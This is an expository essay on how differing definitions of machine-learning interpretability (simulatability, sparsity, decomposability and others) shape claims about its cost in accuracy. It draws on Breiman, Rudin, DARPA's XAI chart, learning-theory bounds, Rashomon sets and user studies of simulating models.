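# Competing Definitions of Interpretability and What They Do to Claims About Its Cost

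## Two opposite claims about the cost of interpretability

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a system arrives at its outputs. Researchers agree on little beyond that, and Mittelstadt observes in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* that the field has no broadly agreed definition of "interpretability", "transparency" or "explanation". Researchers still make firm claims about the cost of interpretability. Leo Breiman argued in *Statistical Modeling* (2001) that the methods that are easiest to understand are generally not the ones that predict best. Cynthia Rudin, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must trade off, particularly when the data describe things that are meaningful to people, such as age or income.

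The answer matters because courts, hospitals and lenders use such systems to make decisions about people. If making a system understandable reduces its accuracy, they have to choose between the two; otherwise, they have little reason to accept a system that nobody can follow. People now ask the same question about language models, the systems behind chatbots. A person may want to check a model's written reasoning, simply read it, or take it as a record of how the model reached its answer.

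### Models, parameters and test data

A model is a function that turns an input into a prediction, and its details come from examples instead of a programmer's instructions. Features are the measured properties of the input. Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts to fit the examples.

In the mid-1970s, Breiman worked on a project for the US Environmental Protection Agency, which wanted to identify chemical compounds containing chlorine without paying a chemist to examine each one. The agency had 30,000 compounds of known structure, each with a mass spectrum, a record of the fragments the compound breaks into. Breiman's team divided the compounds at random, built the model on 25,000 and kept the other 5,000 as test data, which are left out of training to measure how the model performs on new cases. The final model's accuracy, the share of cases it classified correctly,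 was about 95% both for compounds with chlorine and for those without it, so its error, the share it got wrong, was about 5%.

That model was a decision tree, a branching series of yes-no questions about the input. Each answer determines the next question, and the last answer leads to a "leaf" that holds the prediction. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A neural network passes the features through layers of small units, each of which takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function. "Deep learning" is the use of networks with many layers. A model class is the set of all models of one form, such as all decision trees.

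### Breiman's grades and DARPA's chart

Breiman treated simplicity and interpretability as the same thing, writing one in brackets after the other. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and random forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, say 50 or 100, each grown with some randomness in the choice of questions. A new case goes down every tree, and the forest predicts the outcome that most of the trees predict.

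He had measurements for the prediction grades, having compared single trees with forests on ten data sets. For the five small sets, he held out a random tenth of the data, trained on the rest, and averaged the error over 100 repetitions. The five larger sets came with separate test data.

| Data set | Error of a single tree (%) | Error of a forest (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 5.9 | 2.9 |
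| Ionosphere | 11.2 | 5.5 |
| Diabetes | 25.3 | 24.2 |
| Glass | 30.4 | 22.0 |
| Soybean | 8.6 | 5.7 |
| Letters | 12.4 | 3.4 |
| Satellite | 14.8 | 8.6 |
| Shuttle | 0.062 | 0.007 |
| DNA | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1 | 6.2 |

The forest is more accurate in every row, by about one percentage point on diabetes and almost eleven on handwritten digits, where the features are the grey levels of 256 pixels. Breiman concluded from results like these that accuracy generally requires more complex methods. He called this the Occam dilemma, after the maxim that simpler is better. He advised going for accuracy first and trying to understand the model afterwards, arguing that a complex model can yield more reliable information about how inputs relate to outputs than a simple model that fits badly.

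The interpretability grades lack comparable evidence. The F is based on the remark that tracing a vote among 100 trees would be a Herculean task, and the A+ is based on Breiman's experience of showing a tree to an audience.

Fifteen years later, the same claim helped to justify a research programme at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. DARPA's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), described an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability. The agency argued that the best-performing methods, such as deep learning, were often the least explainable, and that the most explainable, such as decision trees, were less accurate.

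A chart from the programme illustrates this by plotting learning performance against explainability. Deep learning is at the accurate, opaque end, decision trees are at the explainable end, and other model classes, such as random forests, are in between. David Gunning, the programme's manager, marked the explainability axis "notional" in his slides *Explainable Artificial Intelligence XAI* (2017). Gunning and Aha used the chart again in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), where they introduced it as a "notional graph" of the trade-off.

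### Rudin's reply

Rudin reprinted the chart, which she credits to the 2016 announcement, as an example of blind belief. She objected that nobody had generated it from data and that neither axis had a unit. A reader cannot tell what it would mean for a random forest to be somewhat more explainable than a neural network, or how to check it.

It is also unclear which algorithms would produce the curve, since some find better decision trees than others. CART, a method from 1984, picks its questions one at a time without searching for the best tree overall. Rudin asked whether it would be fair to compare CART with a deep learning model from 2018 and conclude that interpretable models are less accurate. She wrote that methods like CART might use 200 conditions where five would give the same accuracy. The same objection applies to Breiman's comparison, because its single trees also came from CART.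 His figures show how much less accurate CART's trees were than forests, but the gap may be smaller for single trees built by a better method.

Rudin also objected that the chart suggests an experiment in which several algorithms run once on a fixed data set. In practice, an analyst who can read a model will often find mistakes in the data, correct them and train again. Interpretability raised accuracy when Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, from records that included cable accounts going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The large gains came from interpreting the results and reprocessing the data, and the most accurate predictors at the end were models with few parts and meaningful features.

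DARPA had already conceded some of this. Its announcement described measuring how well explanations work as a separate research challenge, and Gunning and Aha wrote that such measurement needs experiments with people. So the chart is best read as a sketch of what many practitioners believed rather than as evidence that they were right.

People who repeat Rudin's claim tend to drop its limits. She denied that the trade-off is necessary, not that it ever occurs, though she reported that she had not yet found a high-stakes problem that required a fully opaque model. Her broadest statement is that simple models often do about as well as neural networks and forests on structured data with meaningful features, once the data is suitably prepared. For images, she claimed only that designers can build some forms of interpretability into a network without losing accuracy.

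One of Rudin's best-known examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its computation requires more than 130 factors. Rudin compared it with a list of three if-then rules based on age, sex and number of past offences, and reported similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. But Rudin counts a model as a black box if it is too complicated to understand or if its owner keeps it secret, and by her own account COMPAS is secret but not complicated. Its documentation suggests that it would be interpretable if the company published it. The comparison is therefore a good argument against buying COMPAS, but it doesn't tell us much about whether complexity improves accuracy. She also cites more direct evidence from studies in which standard machine-learning methods and interpretable ones predicted re-arrest about equally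 well.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argued that Breiman's claim is not generally true, and that by "simple" he seems to have meant only linear models and decision trees that nobody had optimised. She drew on Breiman's own observation that many different models often fit the same data almost equally well, which he named the Rashomon effect. For example, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five of 30 variables for a linear model, and many of the resulting models will usually come within 1% of the best. Rudin infers that a large and varied collection of good models probably contains a simple one. This is a reason to look for such a model, but it does not guarantee that one exists for any particular data set.

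The two positions conflict less than their slogans do, because "generally" and "not necessarily" can both be true. The remaining dispute is largely over which models count as simple.

Studies have not settled the question, partly because researchers measure different things. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) describes a continuing debate between two sides and reports two studies that approach it differently. Johansson and colleagues sorted models by form and found that, across 16 drug-research tasks, the best transparent method trailed random forests by an average of less than 5% in accuracy. Bell and colleagues tested, among other things, whether people could anticipate a model's output, and found no direct trade-off. Averaging these results would be a mistake, since a model can be transparent in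 form and still be hard for its users to predict.

### Several ideas under one word

Before Rudin wrote, Lipton (2016) had complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that researchers often called their models interpretable without defining the word, which covered several distinct ideas. He divided these ideas into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else one can learn from a trained model, whether or not its workings are clear. He admitted that the line between the two is not absolute, but humans show why the distinction is useful, since they can give reasons for their decisions even though nobody can follow the workings of their brains.

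Lipton distinguished three levels of transparency: the whole model, its parts, and the algorithm that trains it. The list below begins with his terms for these. Sparsity, which he mentions only in passing, has its own entry because so much of the work on cost relies on it.

- Simulatability: a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work out the prediction in reasonable time.
- Decomposability: each input, parameter and calculation of the model has an intuitive meaning of its own.
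- Algorithmic transparency: researchers understand the training procedure well enough to prove things about it, such as that it converges to a unique solution.
- Sparsity: the model, or the part of it in use, has few non-zero elements, such as coefficients, rules, leaves, weights or active units.
- Mechanistic understanding: researchers have a tested account of the internal computation by which a trained network produces a behaviour.
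- Post-hoc explanation: someone produces an explanation for a finished model without changing the model.

The meaning of "mechanistic understanding" also varies. Lipton asked whether interpretability might simply mean a "low-level mechanistic understanding" of a model, and Mittelstadt, restating Lipton's scheme, uses the phrase for simulatability. The term now more often refers to reverse-engineering neural networks, which is the sense in the list.

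A model can have one of these properties without the others. Lipton's main example was the common belief that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks. He thought this was uncontroversial for algorithmic transparency. But nobody can step through a linear model with a great many features, and if those features are heavily processed, the weights no longer correspond to anything a person recognises. Lipton concluded that people should settle on a definition of interpretability before making claims about it.

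The reaction of Breiman's own audience can serve as a test of the A+ he gave decision trees for interpretability. In the late 1970s he studied why criminal cases in Colorado took so long. He grew a large decision tree to predict the time from arraignment to sentencing and explained it to the state's assembled judges. One of its questions separated District N, where delays were longer, from the other districts. As he left, he heard one judge tell another that he had always known the people in District N were dragging their feet.

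Suppose the tree had 300 leaves and two of the judges disagreed about whether it was interpretable. They agree on its questions, its size and how well it predicts. One calls it interpretable because each question concerns something a judge recognises, and one question has just confirmed a suspicion about District N. The other says it isn't, because nobody can keep 300 leaves in mind, but would accept a tree with seven. The first judge wants decomposability and the second wants sparsity, so no further fact about the tree will settle their disagreement. They will also disagree about the cost of interpretability. If a forest predicts better than the 300-leaf tree, the first judge will count the difference as the cost. The second would have to grow a seven-leaf tree and compare that with the forest instead.

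## Why the cost depends on which models count as interpretable

The two judges accept different trees, so each leaves a different set to choose from. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) builds a general framework for the cost of interpretability on this idea. The paper assumes only that someone can decide whether each model under consideration is interpretable, and it leaves the word undefined. The set of all models under consideration is H, and the interpretable ones form a smaller set, H_I. Requiring interpretability then means choosing a model from H_I instead of from H.

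Many definitions fit this scheme. If H contains decision trees, a limit on their depth can define H_I. If H contains neural networks, H_I could be the networks with no hidden layers, which are linear models. H_I can also depend on human judgment. For example, annotators could look at the regions of an image that most influence each network's output and accept the networks whose regions seem sensible. That set would be hard to define with a formula, but it is still a subset of H, and some of the conclusions below hold for any subset.

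### Why a smaller set can lose or win

Suppose the best model in H_I gets 10% of new cases wrong. That model also belongs to H, so the best model in H gets 10% wrong or fewer. If R(h) is the probability that model h misclassifies a new case, then

min R(h) over H ≤ min R(h) over H_I.

Requiring interpretability can improve accuracy because training does not always find the best model in a set. An analyst has a limited number of examples and has to choose the model that does best on them, but that model's score may be partly due to luck. The chosen model's error therefore has two parts. The approximation error is the error of the best model in the set, regardless of how much data there is. The estimation error is the extra error from choosing with limited data.

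A larger set gives luck more room. Let g be the largest gap, for any model in the set, between its error on the training data and its true error on new cases. Compare the model the analyst chose with the best model in the set:

1. The chosen model's true error is at most its training error plus g.
2. Its training error is no higher than the best model's training error, because the analyst chose the model with the lowest one.
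3. The best model's training error is at most its true error plus g.

The chosen model's true error can therefore exceed the best model's by at most 2g, which limits the estimation error. Removing models from the set can lower g but never raise it, so this limit is no higher for H_I than for H.

The upper bound on g depends on the amount of data and on the capacity of the set of models, meaning how flexibly the models can fit any data. A standard measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the models in the set can label in every possible way. The usual bound shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving the bound takes about four times as much data.

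Restricting the choice to the interpretable models, H_I, raises the approximation error or leaves it unchanged, and usually lowers the estimation error. Accuracy falls if the approximation error rises by more than the estimation error falls, stays the same if the two changes are equal, and improves if the estimation error falls by more. Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that studies reporting a trade-off and studies reporting a gain need not contradict each other.

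### An invented example

A hypothetical lender wants to predict which borrowers will default. It considers three sets of models: all the models its software can fit; the generalized additive models (GAMs), which add up one curve per feature; and the linear models that use at most five features. Each set contains the next. Every one of these linear models is a GAM because a straight line is one kind of curve and a flat line ignores its feature. The figures are invented and give errors in per cent.

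| Set of models | Approximation error | Estimation error, 500 examples | Total, 500 examples | Estimation error, 100,000 examples | Total, 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 8 | 5 | 13 | 0.1 | 8.1 |
| GAMs | 8.5 | 2.5 | 11 | 0.05 | 8.55 |
| Five-feature linear models | 11 | 0.5 | 11.5 | 0.01 | 11.01 |

With 500 examples, requiring a GAM lowers the error by 2 points, and requiring a five-feature linear model lowers it by 1.5. With 100,000 examples, both restrictions raise the error, but the increase is only 0.45 points for GAMs, compared with 2.91 for the linear models.

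The two restrictions also stop improving accuracy at different amounts of data. Suppose more data shrinks all three estimation errors by the same proportion. The linear models lose their advantage over the full set once those errors fall to two thirds of their values at 500 examples, while the GAMs keep theirs until the errors fall to one fifth. Between those points, an analyst who counts GAMs as interpretable could report that interpretability improves accuracy, and an analyst who counts only short linear models could report from the same data that it reduces accuracy.

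### What the theory leaves open

The lender would not know the approximation errors in advance. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that the theory covers only the estimation error term in the sum. Whether a small set contains a good model depends on the problem, so analysts have to judge that from what they know about the problem.

The square-root bound can also be too pessimistic. When the best model in a set makes almost no errors, the gap between training and true error can shrink much faster, in inverse proportion to the number of examples rather than to its square root. A restriction that excludes a nearly perfect model may then both raise the approximation error and slow the fall of the estimation error.

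Neural networks pose a bigger problem. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that the sets of models used in deep learning are so large that the classical bounds become vacuous, allowing any error. Yet deep networks often fit their training data perfectly and still do well on new cases. The division into approximation and estimation error remains valid, since it is only arithmetic, but we cannot infer from a set's larger size that its estimation error will be high.

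The classical theorems concern the simplicity of a set of models. Many recent explanations of why networks do well appeal instead to the simplicity of the particular network that training selects, and Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no theorem connects this kind of simplicity to accuracy on new cases. The classical theorems therefore don't support the expectation that an interpretable network will predict better because that network is "simple".

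For large networks, then, researchers have to measure the cost of a restriction. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at the company Guide Labs did so in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). They trained language models with an added component that expresses part of the model's internal state as a sum of contributions from named concepts. Comparing models with and without the component over a thousandfold range of training computation, they found a small penalty that stayed constant with scale. Their largest model came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with roughly two to 16 times as much computation.

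These are a company's results for its own method. They also depend on counting a model as interpretable even though part of each prediction bypasses the named concepts. A stricter definition that required every part to have a meaning would exclude this model from H_I, and the measured penalty would not apply.

### A restriction that costs computing time

Requiring interpretability can make a good model harder to find without making the best model worse. Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate this with a textbook example, formulas in "3-term disjunctive normal form", or 3-term DNF. Such a formula has three lists of yes-no conditions and outputs "yes" if every condition on at least one list holds. A lender's rule might approve an applicant who has a job and owns a home, or has a guarantor and no past defaults, or has savings and no other loans.

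If some rule of this form classifies every case correctly, restricting the choice to such rules adds no approximation error. Learning one also takes little data, since the sufficient number of examples grows only in proportion to the number of features. Even then, no algorithm can reliably find a good rule in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the number of features, unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most experts believe they are not.

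The problem becomes easy if the analyst accepts a longer formula, built from triples that take one condition from each of the three lists. If the rule's answer is "yes", every condition on some list holds, so every triple contains at least one condition that holds. If the answer is "no", each list has a condition that fails, and those three form a triple in which nothing holds. The rule is therefore equivalent to requiring that every triple contain at least one condition that holds. If each list has four conditions, the 12 original conditions turn into 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 triples.

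A computer can learn this longer form by elimination. With 20 features there are 40 possible conditions, because each feature can be present or absent, which makes 40 × 40 × 40 = 64,000 ordered triples. The algorithm starts with a rule that requires all of them, then deletes every triple that an example labelled "yes" violates. The computation grows only as a fixed power of the number of features. But the amount of data that guarantees success now grows with the cube of the number of features, and the resulting rule may contain too many triples for a person to follow.

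So restricting the search to the interpretable set loses no accuracy and needs less data, but the search may take impossibly long. The example also shows why H_I must contain written forms of models, not just the functions they compute. The three short lists and the 64 triples give the same answer in every case, but a person might accept the lists as interpretable and reject the triples.

When an exact search would take too long, analysts use shortcuts, which may miss the best model in the set even on the training data. Dziugaite and colleagues call the shortfall "optimization error". Rudin's complaint that Breiman judged decision trees by CART, an older algorithm, can be stated more exactly in these terms. She reports that newer algorithms can find accurate trees with few leaves within seconds or minutes, even for large data sets. Better algorithms can therefore reduce the accuracy lost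 to a restriction, even if the definition of interpretability and the data stay the same.

### When many models are nearly as good as the best

Restricting the choice to interpretable models does not necessarily exclude every accurate one. According to Fazelpour's *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), a trade-off arises only if the set of interpretable models and the set of accurate models have no member in common. The set of accurate models, called the Rashomon set after the effect that Breiman described, contains every model whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the best model's error, usually measured on the training data.

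Whether a model belongs to the Rashomon set depends on the tolerance the analyst chooses. In the lender's case, the best model of all has a true error of 8%, the best GAM 8.5%, and the best five-feature linear model 11%. A tolerance of one percentage point includes the GAM but not the linear model, while a tolerance of three points includes both. "No trade-off" in this sense means that the loss of accuracy is too small for the analyst to care about, though it may still be more than zero.

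Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, supply the mathematics behind Rudin's inference that a large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model. They first assume, artificially, that the simple models are a random selection from all the models. If there are 100,000 models and 1% of them are nearly as good as the best, a random selection of 526 will almost certainly include a good one, and their guarantee for the simpler set holds with 99% probability. If only 0.1% are good, the selection has to contain 5,156 models.

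Nobody chooses simple models at random, as they acknowledge, so their main argument replaces randomness with two assumptions. The first is that every good model has a simple model close to it, meaning one that gives similar outputs. The second is that the loss, the measure of error, changes smoothly, so a small change in a model's outputs causes only a small change in its error. If the Rashomon set has room for several balls that do not overlap, each centred on a good model, then each ball also contains a simple model. A Rashomon set with room for more balls therefore contains more simple models.

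The argument can fail if either assumption is false. The simple models might be clustered in a part of H far from the good models. Or they might be spread evenly, but error might jump so sharply that a model close to a good one is bad. Semenova and colleagues admit that most of their conditions are not easy to verify in practice.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption that every good model has a simple model close to it. If so, the best model has one too, and smoothness ensures that this simple model's error is not much higher. The size of the Rashomon set determines whether this increase falls within the tolerance, and how many such simple models there are. A large Rashomon set is therefore weak evidence without some reason to think that simple models can imitate the good ones.

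*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes an easy test for a large Rashomon set. An analyst runs several different algorithms, such as neural networks, random forests and logistic regression, and checks whether they perform about equally well. If they do, the set is probably large, and looking for a simple model is more likely to be worth the effort.

Rudin cites an early case of this pattern from Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scoring at Fair Isaac and wrote a comment on Breiman's 2001 paper. Hoadley found that all his models using 27 to 36 borrower characteristics performed equally well on test data. One of his scorecards, which add up points for each characteristic, slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman replied that Fair Isaac's method was an exception. Rudin considers it the norm, but only for problems with noisy outcomes, where cases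 with identical features can turn out differently, as when only one of two borrowers with the same records repays. Image recognition lacks this noise, since a picture of a chair always shows a chair. She accepts that complex networks dominate there and in language processing, and thinks the Rashomon effect may be weaker in both.

The conclusion also depends on what "simple" means. In the theorems, a set of models is simpler if it has lower capacity, and the main example is a scoring system, a linear model with few non-zero weights, all of them whole numbers. For Rudin, a model is simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper. That includes GAMs and well-optimised trees, which she thinks Breiman left out. A linear model that includes age must change the predicted risk by the same amount for each year, but an offender's risk of rearrest falls with age and then levels off, a curve that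 a GAM can follow. On such a problem, Breiman's simple models might all lie outside the Rashomon set while some of Rudin's lie inside it, and each of them would be right about the trade-off for the models they call simple.

Low capacity does not guarantee that a model's parts mean anything. A scoring system with five whole-number weights is simple by the theorems' definition even if its features are the outputs of an opaque process. The Rashomon argument gives a reason to expect that an accurate sparse model exists, but we would need a separate argument to show that an accurate model with meaningful parts exists.

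### The price of interpretability

In *The Price of Interpretability*, Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019) replace the single cut-off with a scale. They note that people read a model piece by piece, so they build it up in "interpretable steps", such as changing one coefficient of a linear model or splitting one leaf of a tree. The simplest score counts the steps needed to reach the finished model, which is the number of non-zero coefficients for a linear model and the number of splits for a tree. The price of interpretability is then a curve showing the lowest error achievable at each score.

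Each score on the scale defines a set of interpretable models, those that score at least that well, and looser sets contain all the models in stricter ones. Relaxing the limit therefore only adds models to choose from, so the curve can never show a benefit from a stricter limit if the analyst measures error on the data used for fitting. The analyst has to measure error on new cases to see a gain like the one the lender made with 500 examples.

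Counting steps also ignores how sensible the steps are. In a toy example, the task is to estimate a child's age from height and weight, both rescaled to a common range. The best linear model multiplies height by 2.12 and subtracts 0.94 times weight, for an average squared error of 0.25. A reader can build this model in two steps, starting with either coefficient. Starting with height gives an intermediate model with an error of 1.13. Starting with weight gives an error of 4.74, worse than the 2.04 from having no coefficients, because the weight-only model predicts that heavier children are younger.

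Someone who cares about the first step could choose the best model with one coefficient, which has an error of 0.42, and then make the best single addition to it, but the resulting model has an error of 0.39 instead of 0.25. To represent such preferences, Bertsimas and colleagues score a model by adding up its errors after each step, with weights that depend on a number called gamma. A large gamma penalizes additional steps heavily and so favours sparse models. With a small gamma, the early steps get most of the weight, which favours models that predict well from the start, even if they take many steps.

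The price curve for the same data changed shape as gamma went from 0.5 to 1 to 10. At 10, it nearly broke into three pieces, for models with zero, one and two features. The curve therefore gives the price of one definition of interpretability, for one data set and one class of models. An analyst cannot use it to choose gamma.

### Limits of the subset model

The framework of Dziugaite and colleagues treats interpretability as a yes-or-no property of a whole model. It does not allow for people to disagree about whether a model is interpretable, or for a model to be interpretable on only some inputs. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) describes hybrid models in which a tree handles some inputs itself and defers the rest to a black box. Deferring more inputs makes the hybrid more accurate but less interpretable, so the trade-off is between accuracy and the share of cases a person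 can follow.

The framework also requires that the decision about what counts as interpretable not depend on the training sample, though it may depend on separate data. Suppose an analyst fits thousands of models, sees which ones fit well, and only then labels those with a plausible story interpretable. The final list may be short, but any model in H could have made it by fitting the sample well by chance, so the low upper bound for a small set no longer applies. Many real judgements of interpretability probably break this rule, since people tend to form them while looking at a model they have just trained.

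Some demands for interpretability do not restrict the choice of model. Fazelpour notes that many post-hoc explanation methods work on any model. If such an explanation is enough, H_I is the same as H and the requirement does not reduce accuracy, though the explanation may be unreliable. Other demands restrict the choice indirectly. A hospital that wants dependable confidence intervals may end up with a linear model, because the theory behind them is better established for linear models than for deep networks.

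Finally, the basic inequality applies when one set of models contains the other, but different definitions of interpretability often pick out sets that only partly overlap. For example, one definition might allow linear models with at most five features of any kind, while another allows GAMs with any number of features, provided people recognise them. A five-feature model built on opaque features belongs only to the first set, and a GAM with 200 familiar features belongs only to the second. Neither set can contain a better model than the best in H, but which of them contains the better model depends on the data, including whether the opaque features or the familiar ones are more informative. A low cost under one definition therefore puts no upper limit on the cost under the other.

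## Models a person can work through by hand (simulatability)

Lipton starts from the strictest sense of transparency, in which a person can contemplate the whole model at once. He derives simulatability from this and defines it as a person's ability to work out the model's prediction in reasonable time. The definition fits the common view that a linear model with few non-zero weights is more interpretable than one that uses every feature.

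Lipton admitted that a "reasonable" time is subjective, but he thought the possible answers span only several orders of magnitude because human cognition is so limited. That still leaves room for disagreement, since a limit of one minute and a limit of 17 hours differ by a factor of about a thousand. Even so, any limit in that range would exclude many models. A neural network with a billion parameters performs roughly a billion multiplications for one prediction, and a person who spent ten seconds on each would need more than 300 years.

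### Model size and prediction length

Lipton distinguished two versions of the definition, one that limits the total size of the model and one that limits the computation needed for a single prediction. The size version is close to sparsity, because people usually measure size by counting parts. The two versions give the same answer for a linear model without zero weights, since every weight enters every prediction, but they can give opposite answers for a large decision tree, since each prediction follows only one path through it.

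Suppose a lender's decision tree asks every applicant 12 questions. Each question doubles the number of branches, so the tree has 2¹² = 4,096 leaves and 4,095 different questions. At ten seconds a question, a clerk can work out one applicant's result in two minutes, and a tree twice as large would add only one question per applicant. Reading the whole tree would take more than 11 hours, and the clerk would still not have all of it in mind. The tree is therefore simulatable if the limit applies to a single prediction, but not if it applies to the whole model.

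Which version matters depends on what the person wants to know. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, describe a defence attorney who wants to verify a client's risk score and argue about how small changes in the facts would alter it. The attorney can do this by following a few paths through the tree. A regulator checking whether the lender's tree ever refuses someone because of a postcode would have to read all 4,095 questions.

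A decision tree whose paths differ in length can also be easier to simulate for one input than for another. In an example tree from Slack and colleagues, one input reaches its leaf at depth 5 after 17 elementary operations, and another at depth 10 after 32.

Researchers who build simulatability into training have to choose a version of it. *Beyond Sparsity* (2017) describes a method that penalises a neural network if a person could not easily simulate its predictions. The method fits a decision tree to the network's outputs and counts the average number of questions on the way to a leaf. The lender's tree scores 12 by that measure, and the thousands of questions on other branches don't count. The person would also work through the fitted tree instead of the network, so how well this simulates the network depends on the tree's fidelity, meaning how closely it reproduces the network's outputs.

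### Why no model class is simulatable as such

Lipton concluded that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, because a large enough example of any of them can be less transparent than a compact neural network. A linear model with 10,000 non-zero weights needs 10,000 multiplications per prediction. A network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output needs nine, plus a few additions and comparisons. Most adults could work through that network with a calculator, while almost nobody would finish the calculation for the linear model.

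*Interpretable Machine Learning* also says that linear models with hundreds of features and deep decision trees are "not that interpretable anymore", though a reader may still be able to interpret their parts individually. Someone who calls decision trees simulatable therefore must say how large a tree they mean and which version of the limit they are using. The resulting set of interpretable models will include small models from many classes but exclude large ones from the same classes.

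### Asking people to run a model

Slack and colleagues tested how well people can do this. They recruited 1,000 people with at least a high school education through Prolific, a website for online studies, and analysed the responses of the 930 who said they had tried their best and passed a simple addition check. Each person worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression (a linear model that converts its total into a probability between 0 and 1) and a small neural network, in random order.

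Participants saw the tree as a flow chart and the other two models as worksheets with blanks for each multiplication and sum. The network's worksheet had one page per layer. Participants first worked out the model's yes-or-no prediction for one input, then answered a "what if" question about the same input with one value changed. For the worksheet models, they could see their earlier working but had no blanks for redoing it.

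| Model | Correct prediction | Correct what-if answer | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

Half of the correct answers were "yes", so guessing would give about 50% on either task. Participants did not do detectably better than that on the what-if questions about networks. On the first task, the difference between logistic regression and the network was small enough to be due to chance, perhaps because the two worksheets looked similar.

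The percentages also overstate how many participants could work through the models, because they include correct guesses. If everyone who failed to carry out the calculation guessed at random, only about 54% of participants worked out the tree's prediction, 27% the logistic regression's and 20% the network's. Yet no model had more than five features. Slack and colleagues had planned a version with ten, but dropped it after the task took too long in pilot studies. They suspect that some participants never understood the worksheets, in which case some of the failures are due to the presentation rather than the models.

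They also tested whether the number of operations a model performs could predict human success. People took longer as the count rose, both for predictions and for what-if answers, and some spent more than 30 minutes on a network. Accuracy fell clearly with the count only for trees. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, which suggests a ceiling at around 100 operations. No tree or logistic regression in the study was that large, so the ceiling might reflect something about networks rather than the number of operations.

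Steps also differ in difficulty. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), people worked with decision sets, which are collections of if-then rules. Having to learn new concepts slowed them down more than extra length did, and repeated conditions had little effect. Predicting the output was the fastest task. Questions about how a change would affect the output took longest, and people answered them least accurately.

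None of this measures how much accuracy a model loses by being simulatable. Slack and colleagues deliberately used artificial data so simple that all three kinds of model could classify every test case correctly. People's success therefore could not depend on the models' accuracy.

### Simulating a model and noticing its mistakes

People often want a simulatable model so that they can catch its errors. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments that tested whether simulatability helps them do this. The 3,800 participants, recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, Mechanical Turk, estimated apartment prices on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear model.

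The first experiment divided 1,250 people into five groups. Each of four groups saw a model with either two or eight features, and saw either its weights or only its predictions. The fifth group had no model. The two-feature model added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, then subtracted $260,000, so it predicted $1,015,000 for an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet. The two models gave the same rounded predictions for the ten ordinary test apartments, so differences among the four groups with a model came from what people saw.

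After ten practice apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict for new ones. People who saw the two-feature formula made the smallest errors, as the researchers had expected. People who saw all eight weights made larger errors than even those who saw no weights and had only the practice predictions to go on. Yet anyone who can do long multiplication could work out an eight-feature linear model's prediction with a pencil. A definition that requires only that people be able to work out a model's predictions will therefore count some models as interpretable that people fail to simulate in practice.

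The test of error detection used apartments with odd layouts. The formula adds value for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it valued a made-up apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms at $1,516,000. People who could see the weights stayed closer to this inflated figure in their own estimates than people who could not. The groups who saw the weights also made worse estimates for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which the two-feature model overpriced by $541,000. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical US levels, produced similar results.

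So the group that simulated the model best was not better at correcting its mistakes. These results don't show that simulating a model well makes people miss errors, because the group that saw eight weights simulated worst and was also among the groups that corrected less. The comparison is also between groups that saw different displays, so it doesn't show whether the better simulators within a group caught more mistakes.

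The third and fourth experiments suggest that seeing the model's weights distracted people. When 1,000 new participants wrote down their own price estimates before they heard about the model, seeing the weights no longer affected how much they corrected its errors. In the last experiment, some of the 800 participants received a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Those who saw the two-feature formula again corrected less if they had no warning, but the gap essentially disappeared among people who were warned. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers on the screen kept people from noticing the odd layout.

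The researchers, however, found the model's weakness by reading its weights, which showed that it overvalued bathrooms. They designed the unusual apartments to exploit this. A simulatable model can help someone with time to look for flaws but do little for someone pricing one apartment after another.

### Why simulatability tends to be expensive

People give models increasingly large tasks, but human memory and patience stay roughly the same. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) argues that simulatability is hard to achieve in practice because models quickly exceed the capacity of short-term memory. Pen and paper can reduce how much a person has to remember when working through a single prediction, but the work still takes time.

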